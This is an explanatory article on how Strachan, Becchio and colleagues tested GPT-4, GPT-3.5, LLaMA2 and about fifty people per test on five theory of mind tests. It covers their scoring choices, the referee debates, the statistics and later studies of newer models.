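# How Strachan, Becchio and colleagues built their theory of mind tests for GPT-4, LLaMA2 and people

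## Why the authors tested language models the way psychologists test people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots and people the same tests of how well they understand other minds. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study on 20 May 2024. Its corresponding authors were James Strachan, a research fellow at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, and Cristina Becchio, and their ten colleagues came from institutions in Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States. The chatbots ran on language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and LLaMA2 from Meta. Newer models have long since replaced them, so the scores now matter mostly for what they show about the method.

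Theory of mind is the ability to track what other people believe, want, know and intend. The authors introduce it with an example in which a friend remarks on how warm the room is while you are beside a closed window. The remark is literally about the temperature, but most people hear a polite request to open the window because they think about what the friend wants and believes.

The term "theory of mind" goes back to a 1978 article by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have one. Psychologists have since devised dozens of tasks to test it, including timing people's reactions, tracking where infants look, and asking people to read mental states from photographs of eyes. Strachan's team regards theory of mind as a set of connected abilities and chose five of the language-based tests. All five consist of short written stories, and they cover false beliefs, irony,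 faux pas, hints and "strange stories", in which a character says or does something not literally true.

### The dispute of 2023

In February 2023 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in recent language models. He had tested them on false belief tasks, stories in which a character's belief no longer fits the facts. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 such tasks, about the level of six-year-old children.

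The Harvard cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman did not think language models had a theory of mind, though he said in Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* that it would be "a watershed moment" if they did. Small changes to the test stories, such as making a container transparent, made the models answer wrongly. Shapira and colleagues ran a wider set of tasks the same year, found similar failures, and attributed the earlier successes to shallow heuristics. Ullman also warned that people are easily fooled because we tend to attribute a theory of mind to anything that looks like an agent.

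Strachan's team began closer to the sceptics, and Becchio told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that they had expected the models to fail. Their results matched what both camps had reported. The models did nearly perfectly on standard false belief stories, but the GPT models did badly on stories altered in Ullman's way. The two camps therefore disagreed mainly about what could be concluded from the data.

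### Varied tests, repeated runs, measured people

Strachan, Becchio and colleagues objected that recent claims of human-like theory of mind in models rested on "single tests or even single items". They put this most bluntly in the *Peer Review Information*, the file of referees' reports and replies that accompanies their article in Nature Human Behaviour.

Someone who can follow a story about a double bluff can presumably follow a simpler one, but a language model that solves a task hard even for adults may still fail one that people find trivial. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass another, and the results varied accordingly. A study using only the false belief test would have found the three models and the human participants tied near the top, while one using only the faux pas test would have found LLaMA2 ahead of the humans and GPT-3.5 close to zero. On hints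 and strange stories, GPT-3.5 matched people and LLaMA2 scored below them.

The authors also ran every test many times, because chat systems choose their words partly at random and the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. A single transcript shows only one of those possible answers. Each run took place in a fresh chat with no memory of the last. People in the 2023 dispute often traded single examples, and one of the paper's referees also supported an objection with a single altered story put to GPT-4, while admitting that the authors could object to relying on one example.

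Strachan and colleagues' most distinctive demand was that people take the tests too. Ullman had described the altered stories as containing "small perturbations that shouldn't matter to an entity that has ToM". This assumed that the changes wouldn't matter to people, which nobody had checked. When Strachan's team did, its human participants failed on half of the alterations. The team concluded that researchers should not confuse what humans "ought to" find trivial with what they actually find trivial.

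An early draft illustrated the faux pas test with a story about an Uncle Tom and an apple pie. A referee with expertise in GPT models agreed with the chatbot that it was unclear whether Uncle Tom knew what sort of pie it was. The authors checked their human data and found that people averaged 78.40% on that story, the second-lowest score for any item. They replaced it in the text with a story about new curtains, on which people scored 92.16%. Without the human scores, a noncommittal answer about the pie would have looked like a plain failure of social understanding, even though roughly one in five human answers was also incorrect.

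Philosophers call the mistake of skipping this step *anthropofabulation*, which means scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Buckner coined the term in 2013, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies it to AI.

The referee who had offered the altered story replied that the models did much worse than people on such items, and that "people get some of this wrong too" leaves open whether models and people get them wrong for the same reasons. The referee seems right, since a human score can show that an item is hard, but finding out why takes further experiments.

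### Machine behaviour and machine psychology

This approach treats the model as a closed box, and the researchers had little choice with GPT-4 because OpenAI does not release its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. OpenAI also kept updating the system, and a referee worried that nobody could replicate the results, so the researchers added LLaMA2, whose weights anyone can download. Even researchers with full access to a model's weights would find none labelled "belief" or "intention". Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people and animals, so they vary what goes in, record what comes out, and reason about what happens in between.

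Two research programmes apply that approach to machines, and *machine behaviour* is the broader one. Iyad Rahwan and an interdisciplinary group proposed it in *Nature* in 2019, before chatbots of this kind existed, as a field that would study AI systems in their surroundings, much as ethologists study animals. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as combining knowledge of the technology itself (algorithms, data structures, training) with knowledge of the environment in which people use it. For a basic language model, the behaviour studied is the text it produces.

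*Machine psychology* is narrower than machine behaviour. Thilo Hagendorff's *Machine Psychology* (2023) argued for studying language models with psychological methods, and his research group, in IRIS3D's *New Publication* (2024), describes this as treating the models as participants in psychological experiments. Strachan's team drew on machine psychology from the start and added the reference to machine behaviour later, when a referee pointed out that the idea predated large language models.

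### Competence, performance and a fair comparison

Testing a machine with a human experiment raises an old problem from the study of infants and animals, which may know more than their behaviour shows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, brought the problem into AI research, mainly with examples from image recognition. *Competence* is what a system knows, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. *Performance* is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's work on language. For example, a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb.

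Babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they drop their toys because they lack motor control, not because they don't expect unsupported things to fall. Adjusting a test to remove this kind of limitation can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case for a real gap in competence.

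Firestone calls a comparison *species-fair* when it makes allowance for constraints like these, and describes three ways to do it:

- Experimenters can put human limits on the machine, for instance by passing images through a model of the retina before the machine classifies them.
- They can put the machine's limits on people. Some image classifiers label a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd until one notices that they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
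- They can give each species its own version of the task. Nobody rewards rats with dollars.

Strachan and colleagues use the phrase in a more modest sense. They gave models and people the same written stories, one after another, collected free-text answers, and scored them by the criteria psychologists already used for the human tests. This made the test conditions the same but did not remove every constraint that differed between models and people. The GPT models, for example, had been trained to avoid unsupported statements, and the researchers came to suspect that this training, rather than a lack of understanding, caused those models' poor faux pas scores. Their follow-up, which reworded the question so that a model with this training could still answer it, is closer to what Firestone meant.

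They also used the distinction to interpret their results. They wrote that GPT models "may be competent", in that they can compute something like inferences about mental states, yet perform differently from people because they do not make such inferences spontaneously to reduce uncertainty. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) also builds on the distinction. Its stated aim is to compare models fairly with human cognition, not to argue that they should resemble it.

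### A test made for subjects with minds

Firestone mostly warns against reading too much into failure. The main objection to the study is that a language model's success on these tests may not show theory of mind. Psychologists designed the tests for people, and a pass counts as evidence of theory of mind only given certain background facts about the person taking them.

The same sceptical referee saw little use in showing that GPT-4 can pass tests that have been in the literature for decades. The authors answered that the published tests are a dependable benchmark because they have high validity and reliability for measuring human social skills. They also pointed out that GPT-4 did not pass all of them.

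The referee responded with an example from arithmetic. If a child correctly answers 241 × 3728, that is good evidence that the child can multiply, because the child has almost certainly never seen the problem before. But if a machine's training text contains 10,000 copies of "241 * 3728 = 898448", its correct answer is no evidence that it can multiply. In the same way, the referee argued, the classic false belief story is a great test for four-year-olds, who have not memorised thousands of examples of it, but it is "the lowest bar to clear" for a language model.

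The referee had the stronger argument about validity. A test is valid for a particular population, so a century of good results with people would not make it valid for a text generator. In their second reply, the authors pointed instead to the irony test, which was not publicly available online, and to the new and altered stories, because the models were less likely to have memorised this material.

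They also gave their own argument for the objection. The false belief test is hard for people because they have to set aside what they themselves know about where the object is. A system with no body or viewpoint of its own may have nothing to set aside. If so, the model and the child can give the same answer even though only the child has overcome the difficulty that the test was designed to pose.

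The month after publication, Strachan conceded in an interview with the psychology news site PsyPost that the tests rely on assumptions that are fair to make about people but inappropriate for language models, such as "that the subject has a mind in the first place" (Dolan, 2024, *Stunning AI discovery*). The study measured only performance, so it could not support deep conclusions about any processes in the models that might correspond to cognition. Theory of mind also involves much more than answering test questions in isolation, and there was no evidence yet that models could use such inferences to guide how they interact with people. Strachan still found the results surprising. Models that learn from the statistics of language can solve these tasks, which suggested to Strachan that much of how people reason about one another is present in language itself.

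The article's wording reflects this caution, although one referee thought the experiments "conclusively demonstrate" human-level theory of mind in GPT-4 and found the abstract "surprisingly lukewarm". The published abstract describes behaviour "consistent with the outputs of mentalistic inference in humans", a claim about answers that leaves open how the models reach them.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) now provide some evidence on the second of Strachan's limits. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* replaced stories with repeated games, in which a player has to predict an opponent and act on the prediction. In one game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. GPT-4.1 did too when the prompt required it to predict the employer's move first, but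 it earned far less without that step. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning to opponents of varying sophistication better than people did. These results show models using predictions about another player to choose their own moves. But the opponents were computer algorithms, so the study doesn't yet test the ordinary dealings with people that Strachan had in mind.

### What a theory of mind test should measure

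Ullman returned to the dispute two years later. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of it to an ambiguity in what it means to "have" a theory of mind. Suppose someone observes an agent's action *A* and uses a mental procedure *f* to attribute a mental state *M* to the agent. Given the same *A*, a model produces its own attribution *M′* by its own procedure *f′*. One can ask whether *M* = *M′*, meaning that the model's answers match people's, or whether *f* = *f′*, meaning that it reaches them the same way.

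A system can easily give the same answers as people without reaching them the same way. Animal researchers sometimes put a red dot on an animal's forehead and show it a mirror; if it touches its own forehead, they infer that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but we would learn nothing about self-recognition. On this analysis, most of the favourable evidence about language models, including the results of Strachan and colleagues, concerns matching answers. Most of the unfavourable evidence comes from altered stories meant to expose a difference in procedure, so both sets of evidence can be correct.

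Hu and colleagues want future tests to target the procedure, *f*. This goal is reasonable but demanding, since psychologists disagree about what *f* is in people. Some think we take a theory of how minds produce actions and run it backwards. Others think we simulate the other person's decision using our own decision-making, or that we map visible features directly to mental states.

The two camps have moved closer on method. Hu and colleagues cite the finding that people also do worse on the altered stories, and recommend comparing models with measured human performance "instead of implicitly assuming that humans will be at ceiling". They also want researchers to state what else a story requires of the reader, such as knowing what "transparent" means, and they prefer openly available models that nobody updates between tests. That preference is a reason not to rely on GPT-4, and it supports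 the referee's request for LLaMA2.

By late 2026 much of this had become standard practice. In November, Nicolas Yax and Stefano Palminteri of the École normale supérieure in Paris posted a methods chapter, *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology* (2026), which defends behavioural experiments as a practical way to study systems whose scale and undisclosed training make them opaque. The chapter lists things to control, including randomness in the answers, sensitivity to prompt wording, and test items that have leaked into the training data. Yax and Palminteri start at an earlier step than Strachan's team did, with the model's *umwelt*, a biologist's word for the world as a particular creature perceives it. They argue that how a model takes in and acts on its world should shape what researchers expect of it beforehand and which tasks they can meaningfully give it.

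## The five tests and how answers were scored

Strachan and colleagues wanted their tests to cover abilities ranging from those that people find fairly easy, such as understanding an indirect request, to harder ones, such as recognising irony or explaining an attempt to mislead someone. Four of the five tests came from the psychological literature and had already been validated for use with people, but the irony test had not been validated.

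Most of the test material comes from clinical research. Rhiannon Corcoran used the hinting task to study schizophrenia, and the strange stories, the faux pas test and the irony stories come from studies of autism. Tests like these are good at identifying people who find social reasoning difficult. They are probably worse at separating adults who find it easy, because such adults get most items right, which also leaves a model little room to score far above them.

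The team also wrote new stories for every test except irony, keeping the logic of the published stories but changing the names, places and events.

| Test | Adapted stories | New stories | Points per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 4 | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Hinting | 10 | 6 | 0 or 1 |
| Irony | 12 | none | 0 or 1 |
| Strange stories | 8 | 4 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Faux pas | 10 | 5 | 0 or 1 |

### False belief

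In one false belief story, Lucy puts a carton of orange juice in the cupboard and goes to school. While she is out, Mia moves it to the fridge. The question is where Lucy will look for the juice when she gets home. The right answer is the cupboard, because Lucy doesn't know about the move. Readers have to base their answer on what Lucy believes, even though they know the juice is in the fridge.

The four adapted scenarios come from the sandbox task, which Bernstein and two colleagues used in 2011 to compare younger and older adults. An answer had to name one of the two hiding places, so "He'll look in the room" counted as an error.

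Each story also has a true belief version, in which the second character moves a different object. If Mia put a jar of jam in the fridge and left the juice alone, Lucy's belief would still be correct and she would look in the cupboard. This control helps researchers interpret mistakes, because someone who just names the last place mentioned will answer "the fridge" in both versions, while someone who knows where the juice is but ignores Lucy's point of view will go wrong only in the false belief version.

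The control does not catch the opposite habit of always naming the place where the character left the object, because the cupboard is the right answer both times. Jones, Trott and Bergen closed this gap in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (2024) with a true belief version in which the character knows that the object has moved, so the right answer is the new place. They also varied which place the story mentions first and last. Their test is one of six in a battery called EPITOME, which also covers strange stories and indirect requests. Strachan and colleagues did add two "catch" stories with a slightly different structure, but they left the results out of the article as beyond its goals.

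### Hinting

The hinting task uses hints like a friend's remark that the room is warm, made while you are standing beside a closed window. A correct answer must say both what the speaker means and what the speaker wants the listener to do. "She's too hot" would score nothing because it doesn't say that she wants you to open the window.

In the original test, the experimenter asked a follow-up question when an answer was incomplete, and a person who then got it right could earn partial credit. Strachan and colleagues dropped the follow-up questions and gave one point for a complete first answer, using criteria that Gil and colleagues had published. This made the test stricter for both people and models, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier studies.

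Every story in the hinting task ends with a hint, so nobody loses marks for finding hints everywhere. Jones and colleagues included a test in which this habit does lose marks. In one of its stories, somebody in a room with a broken heater says that it's cold. The speaker is probably asking someone to turn the heater on if they don't know it's broken, and probably just complaining if they do. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, took every such remark as a request and scored 50%, though people scored only about 62%. A model with the same habit could do well on the hinting task as long as it worked out what each speaker wanted.

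### Irony

The irony stories come from an eye-tracking study of how autistic people read irony, which used the stories to check that participants understood the text. Strachan and colleagues shortened each story so that it ended with a character's remark, and asked whether the character believed it. In an invented example, someone drops a tray of glasses and a friend says, "Very graceful." A reader has to see that the friend means the opposite and is mocking. Each story also has a version with a sincere remark, which catches readers who suspect that every remark is ironic.

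In rare cases, the GPT models contradicted themselves, with answers that began "Yes, they did not believe that…". The coders then ignored the yes or no and judged the explanation. That seems sensible, because a strict rule would have counted a slip in wording as a failure to understand the irony.

### Strange stories

Francesca Happé published the strange stories in 1994 as a more advanced test of theory of mind. The characters lie, bluff and misunderstand each other, and the reader has to explain why one of them said or did something. In one story, Simon has stolen his brother Jim's ping-pong paddle and hidden it either in the cupboard or under his bed. Jim knows Simon never tells the truth. When Jim asks where the paddle is, Simon says it is under the bed. The reader is then asked why Jim will look in the cupboard.

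Strachan and colleagues give an example of an answer at each score, here in paraphrase:

- 0 points: Jim won't look in the cupboard, because Simon told him that the paddle is under the bed.
- 1 point: Simon lied about the hiding place, so Jim can't trust him and needs to check both places.
- 2 points: Jim knows that Simon always lies, so he concludes that the opposite is true and looks in the cupboard.

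The one-point answer mentions trust but leaves out that Jim can use the lie to work out where the paddle is. Such a fine distinction is useful because autistic adults in Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen's (1999) *The Strange Stories Test* could explain the characters' behaviour in terms of mental states but had difficulty finding explanations that fitted the story. Giving full marks for any mention of a mental state would have hidden that difficulty.

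The same adults performed normally on a control task that did not involve mental states, so general trouble with reading could not explain their result. Happé's original set included six control stories for this purpose, as Jones and colleagues describe. Strachan and colleagues used only the stories about mental states, which makes a low score harder to interpret. LLaMA2's weaker explanations might come from a poor grasp of other minds or from weaker reading and writing.

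### Faux pas

A faux pas is a remark that offends someone by accident. In one story, Jill has just moved house and put up some new curtains that she bought with her mother. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and hopes that Jill will get some new ones. Readers then answer four questions:

1. Did someone say something that they should not have said? (Yes.)
2. What did they say that they should not have said? (That the curtains are horrible.)
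3. What had Jill just bought? (Curtains.)
4. Did Lisa know the curtains were new? (No.)

To understand the story, a reader has to see that Jill would feel hurt and that Lisa didn't realize she was being hurtful. The second point isn't stated. Readers infer it because a friend would hardly have been so rude knowingly.

Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues (1999) gave a point for a story in the *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* only if the child answered all four questions correctly. They included the fourth question to check that the child saw the offence as an accident, and they classed it as a control question in their scoring notes. Strachan and colleagues scored only this fourth question.

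They did this after looking at the human answers. Several people had answered no to the first question because they did not want to blame the speaker, as in "No, he didn't say anything wrong because he forgot." These people had understood the faux pas and were excusing it, but they would have scored nothing under the published rule. Still, choosing a scoring rule after seeing the data is risky, and this one favoured the human participants.

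Strachan and colleagues therefore rescored the answers under the original rule and reported the results in their supplement. Human scores fell significantly, while the models' scores hardly changed. The ranking was the same under both rules, with LLaMA2 still about 13 percentage points ahead of people, and people about 27 points ahead of GPT-4 and 67 ahead of GPT-3.5.

The coders were also strict about the fourth answer, accepting only a definite no. This could have penalised the GPT models for caution, since they often replied that it was unclear from the story whether the speaker knew. In a second check, the team credited any model answer that mentioned the speaker's ignorance as a possibility, such as "might not have remembered". Scores rose only marginally, so most of the failed answers had not suggested the right explanation at all.

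One story did not fit the rule. Emma has missed the announcement that Alice won a story competition. Alice tells her, "I'm sorry about your story," and Emma asks what she means. Participants had to say whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard the results. She didn't when she spoke, but she probably did once Emma asked her question. Some people and some models answered yes for that reason, and the coders accepted it. The overall pattern stayed the same when the team left the story out.

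### The apple pie objection

One referee doubted that the fourth question always has one right answer, and sided with the chatbot on the apple pie story. In that story, Kim brings her Uncle Tom an apple pie she helped make for him. He tells her that it looks lovely and that he loves pies, "except for apple, of course!" The expected answer is that Tom didn't know what kind of pie it was.

The referee suggested that Uncle Tom might have thought his family knew he disliked apple pie, when they had forgotten. Something similar had happened to someone close to the referee, with a banana cake, so the referee found it "highly questionable" to mark down a noncommittal answer. That reading arguably supports the expected answer, since a man who trusts his family to remember would not suspect that the pie was apple. But judging by the human scores, people did disagree more about this story than about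 most.

Strachan and colleagues agreed in their reply, which is in the Nature Human Behaviour review file, that intuitions vary, particularly when a story resembles something in a reader's own life. They kept the apple pie story in the test and added a breakdown of scores by story.

Strachan and colleagues found no systematic tendency for people and models to fail on the same stories. This helps to answer the objection that GPT-4's doubts came from real ambiguity in the stories, since people should then have struggled with the same ones. GPT-4 also called it unclear whether Lisa knew about the curtains, though more than nine in ten people committed to an answer on that story.

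### Agreement between coders

People and models wrote their answers freely, so five experimenters had to judge them. Each coded every session of one test and a fifth of the sessions of another, so that two coders' judgements of the same answers could be compared. Strachan and colleagues report initial agreement of over 95% overall, with the lowest agreement, still above 88%, on the strange stories answers of people and GPT-3.5. The group then discussed the disagreements and any answers that a coder had flagged as unclear or unusual.

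These agreement rates are good, but a raw percentage overstates how reliable the scoring is when most answers are plainly right, because two coders will often agree by chance. As a further precaution, Jones and colleagues mixed human and model answers to their strange stories, and the raters did not know that any came from a model. In their methods section, Strachan and colleagues do not mention hiding the source of the answers. This matters little when scoring a plain yes or no, but more when a coder has to decide whether an explanation deserves one point or two.

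### Other batteries

Jones and colleagues also preferred tests designed for people, because psychologists had built them to control for confounds and had validated them as measures of particular abilities. A new test might avoid memorised answers, but it would lack these controls and this validation. They warn that scores on different theory of mind tests often do not correlate even in people, which is another reason to use several. Some of the tasks in EPITOME go further than the five tests. One has up to seven nested mental states, of the form "Alice knows that Bob believes that Charlie…", and another requires readers to infer what the characters in a Hemingway story are feeling.

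In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of 46 tasks and 8,513 multiple-choice questions, including versions of the false belief, hinting, faux pas and strange stories tests. Multiple choice means coders don't have to interpret free answers, but it also changes what a test measures, because a model that must pick one of four options cannot hedge as GPT-4 did. In their faux pas task, the model has to identify the inappropriate remark. Strachan and colleagues also asked about this but left it out of their main score, so the two studies' faux pas scores measure different things.

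Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, the newest from late 2025. Average accuracy was mostly between 90% and 100% on the kinds of task used in earlier benchmarks, so these tasks no longer separate strong models well. The models did worst on tasks about what another person can see, such as which pattern is visible to someone on the far side of an object. Median accuracy on these tasks was about 20%, although people rarely disagreed about the answers. None of the five tests in the 2024 battery was designed to measure the ability to judge what someone else can see.

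## Repeated model sessions compared with human participants

Strachan and colleagues ran each of the five tests 15 times on each model, for a total of 75 sessions per model. Each session was a new chat in which the model answered all the stories in one test, between 7 and 16 depending on the test. The published stories always came before the new ones. Each story began with the same short preamble, and the next story followed once the model had answered.

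The researchers ran the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 sessions by hand on the ChatGPT website in April 2023. At the time, OpenAI limited GPT-4 users to 25 messages every three hours, so the roughly 930 stories in GPT-4's sessions required more than 100 hours of waiting. One experimenter ran all the GPT-4 sessions, and four others shared the GPT-3.5 sessions.

The first manuscript covered only the GPT models, and the team added LLaMA2 half a year later. The referee who worried about replication would have been satisfied if the team had acknowledged this limitation, but the editors of Nature Human Behaviour asked them to repeat the analysis with an open model.

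The researchers used a script to run the LLaMA2 sessions in October and November 2023. They set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next word, to 0.7. They also set "top P" to 0.9, which restricted the choice to the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. The ChatGPT website did not offer these controls, so the researchers could not report equivalent settings for the GPT models.

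The team tested LLaMA2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When LLaMA2 repeated a question instead of answering it, the researchers generated a new answer. These repetitions were rare with the 70B model but so common with the smaller two that the team doubted the quality of those models' data and reported it only in the supplement. Size made a large difference on most tests. On hinting, the 70B model scored about 30 percentage points higher than the 13B model and 53 points higher than the 7B model, but it did not reliably outperform either on irony.

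### Who the 1,907 people were

The researchers recruited the human participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and paid them £12 an hour. The participants were native English speakers aged 18 to 70 with no history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia, and the researchers collected no other information about them. They read each story on its own page of an online survey and typed their answers. The researchers excluded 13 people who had not answered the questions or seemed to have used a language model to answer them.

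The article's abstract gives the size of the human sample as 1,907, but most of these people never took any of the five tests:

- 250 people took the battery in June and July 2023, each doing one test.
- 900 people each answered one story from the belief likelihood test, a follow-up to the faux pas test, in November 2023.
- 757 people each answered one false belief story in the same month, and for about 600 of them it was an altered one.

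Each comparison in the main battery therefore rests on about 50 people, from 48 for hinting to 51 for faux pas. (For false belief the text gives 51 people and a figure caption 49, but only 51 brings the total to 250.)

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, describe the battery as a comparison of three models "against 1,907 human participants". That figure is more than seven times the battery's actual human sample.

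Fifty people per test is enough to detect large differences. But nobody took more than one test, so the study can't show how people's scores on different tests correlate. GPT-4 did well on four tests and badly on the fifth, and we can't tell from these data how unusual that profile would be in a single person.

### What 15 sessions can measure

Strachan and colleagues wrote that each session could count as "a blank slate with a new naive participant" because it took place in a separate chat. This did prevent one session from influencing another, but all 15 sessions came from the same model, so they were not equivalent to 15 different people.

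The spread of GPT-4's scores across 15 sessions shows only how much GPT-4's own answers varied. It is like testing one person 15 times and erasing their memory of the test each time, which would show how steady that person's answers were but reveal very little about anyone else. The 50 people who took each test differed in experience and ability, so their scores give some evidence about people in general.

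That spread also depends on the settings. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answers every time, so all 15 scores would be almost identical. Running 1,500 sessions could produce a much smaller P value, but it wouldn't show how other models would do, or how GPT-4 would do on other stories, since every session used the same model and stories.

The comparisons are still useful if we read them narrowly. They can show that GPT-4, as OpenAI served it in April 2023, did worse than people on these faux pas stories, but not that language models in general do worse. LLaMA2 did better than people on the same stories.

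Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, counted models instead of sessions. They tested 41 open-weight models from five families on 192 false belief passages. In each passage, someone moves an object while another character, say John, is either present or away. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the…", and the researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to each of the two places as the next word. They then calculated:

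log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

A positive value means the model gives a higher probability to the original place, which is correct only if John was away. The researchers didn't need repeated sessions because these probabilities already show how often the model would produce each word.

In 14 of the 41 models, whether John had seen the move reliably shifted the log odds in the right direction. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with an average of 56.4% across all models and 82.7% for people. Comparing models, which repeated sessions with a single model would not allow, showed that larger ones did better, gaining about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor training to follow instructions made a reliable difference.

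Models from one family in Trott and colleagues' sample are not fully independent either, because they share much of their design and training. The sample also left out the leading closed models, and its largest models had only around 32 billion parameters.

These scores are lower than LLaMA2's perfect false belief results in 2023, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. Always naming the original place earns full marks in the 2024 battery but would score only 50% on the passages that Trott and colleagues used, because in half of them John knows about the move.

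Researchers still often count each run of a model as a participant. Sohail and colleagues report a sample of 2,099 "LLM agents" alongside 251 people in their study of strategic games, though the agents came from only four model families. Chen and colleagues ran each text 30 times on 12 models but reported the results separately for each model. Their human participants rated gratitude higher when they read a story from the recipient's side than from the helper's. This difference was reliably smaller in 11 of the 12 models, which is better evidence about models in general than thousands of runs of one model would be.

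### One story per chat or all of them

The referee who had asked for an open model also wondered why the team did not start a new chat for every story. Within a chat, a model's earlier answers remain part of the text it responds to, so it can pick up a pattern. Giving each person and each chat a single question would avoid this, and the referee noted that it would be cheap.

Strachan and colleagues replied that they had kept each test whole to preserve its content validity, meaning how well a test covers everything it is supposed to measure. This reason is not very convincing, because coverage depends on which stories are in the test, and those are the same whether they are given in one chat or in separate chats. A better reason is that psychologists validated these tests by giving people all the stories in a row. The researchers did adopt the referee's suggestion for the belief likelihood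 test and the altered false belief stories, which had no validated format to preserve.

They also checked whether a story's position in the session affected the score. They found no effect for GPT-4 or LLaMA2, though GPT-4 made so few mistakes on most tests that an effect would have been hard to see. GPT-3.5 did better on later stories in the irony and strange stories tests, but worse on later ones in the faux pas test.

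The order was fixed, so the later stories might have been easier or harder than the earlier ones. The team ran these three tests on GPT-3.5 again with the stories in random order. The effect disappeared for faux pas and strange stories, so the particular stories had probably caused it there. It remained for irony, where the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of nearly 1.5 with each later position in the session.

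The irony rerun used only ironic remarks, so the right answer was the same every time, and GPT-3.5 may have picked up on that. But its scores had also risen during the original sessions, which mixed ironic and sincere remarks. Either way, GPT-3.5 improved as the session went on, so its irony score depends partly on the length of the test, and its later answers don't show how it would respond without the earlier stories.

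### How the scores compared

The researchers scored each model session and each person as a proportion of the available points. They then compared each model with people using a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the scores from both groups together and is used to check whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. The test does not assume a bell-shaped distribution, so it suits data in which many scores are at or near the maximum.

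With many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest P value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The team measured the size of each difference as r = Z/√N, where Z is the standardised test statistic and N is the number of scores. By a common convention, an r of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

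The article's "Z" values do not fit this formula. For GPT-4 on faux pas, an r of 0.55 and 66 scores imply a Z with an absolute value of about 4.5, but the article prints −0.40. The table below therefore gives only P and r.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | At ceiling, like people | At ceiling, like people | At ceiling, like people |
| Irony | Above people (P = 0.040, r = 0.32) | Below people (P < 0.001, r = 0.64) | Below people (P < 0.001, r = 0.70) |
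| Faux pas | Below people (P < 0.001, r = 0.55) | Below people (P < 0.001, r = 0.72) | Above people (P = 0.002, r = 0.44) |
| Hinting | Above people (P = 0.040, r = 0.32) | No significant difference (P = 0.626, r = 0.06) | Below people (P < 0.001, r = 0.57) |
| Strange stories | Above people (P < 0.001, r = 0.60) | No significant difference (P = 0.110, r = 0.24) | Below people (P = 0.005, r = 0.41) |

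The false belief scores varied too little for a statistical test. In the irony test, GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some of the ironic ones. LLaMA2 made mistakes on both kinds, which suggests that it was poor at telling them apart.

A high P value can mean that two groups perform alike or that the sample is too small to reveal a difference. For GPT-3.5's two non-significant results, the team therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference. The Bayes factor for hinting was 0.33, so the data fitted "no difference" about three times better, which is modest evidence that GPT-3.5 and people performed alike. For strange stories it was 0.47, which is too close to 1 to be conclusive.

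GPT-4's leads also need careful interpretation. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, put the hinting scores at roughly 100% for GPT-4 and 90% for people, a small gap. The hinting and strange stories tests also reward complete explanations, which chat models tend to write at length, while paid online participants may stop early. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore reflect thoroughness rather than better social understanding.

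The faux pas scores were much further apart. By the same rough estimates, GPT-4 scored 60% and people 90%. GPT-3.5 failed almost every time on all but one of the stories. LLaMA2 scored 100% in all but one session, but follow-up experiments cast doubt on whether it understood the stories any better.

### Scores of newer models

Models released in 2025 do almost perfectly on standard false belief and strange stories tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can write out reasoning before they answer. The stories came from a different battery, which researchers had used in 2023 to compare language models with children.

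Every model got full marks on the ordinary false belief stories. Only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on the harder ones, about what one character believes another believes. GPT-5 got full marks on the strange stories. The other models lost points only on those involving sarcasm and double bluffs, and Claude did about as well with its reasoning switched off.

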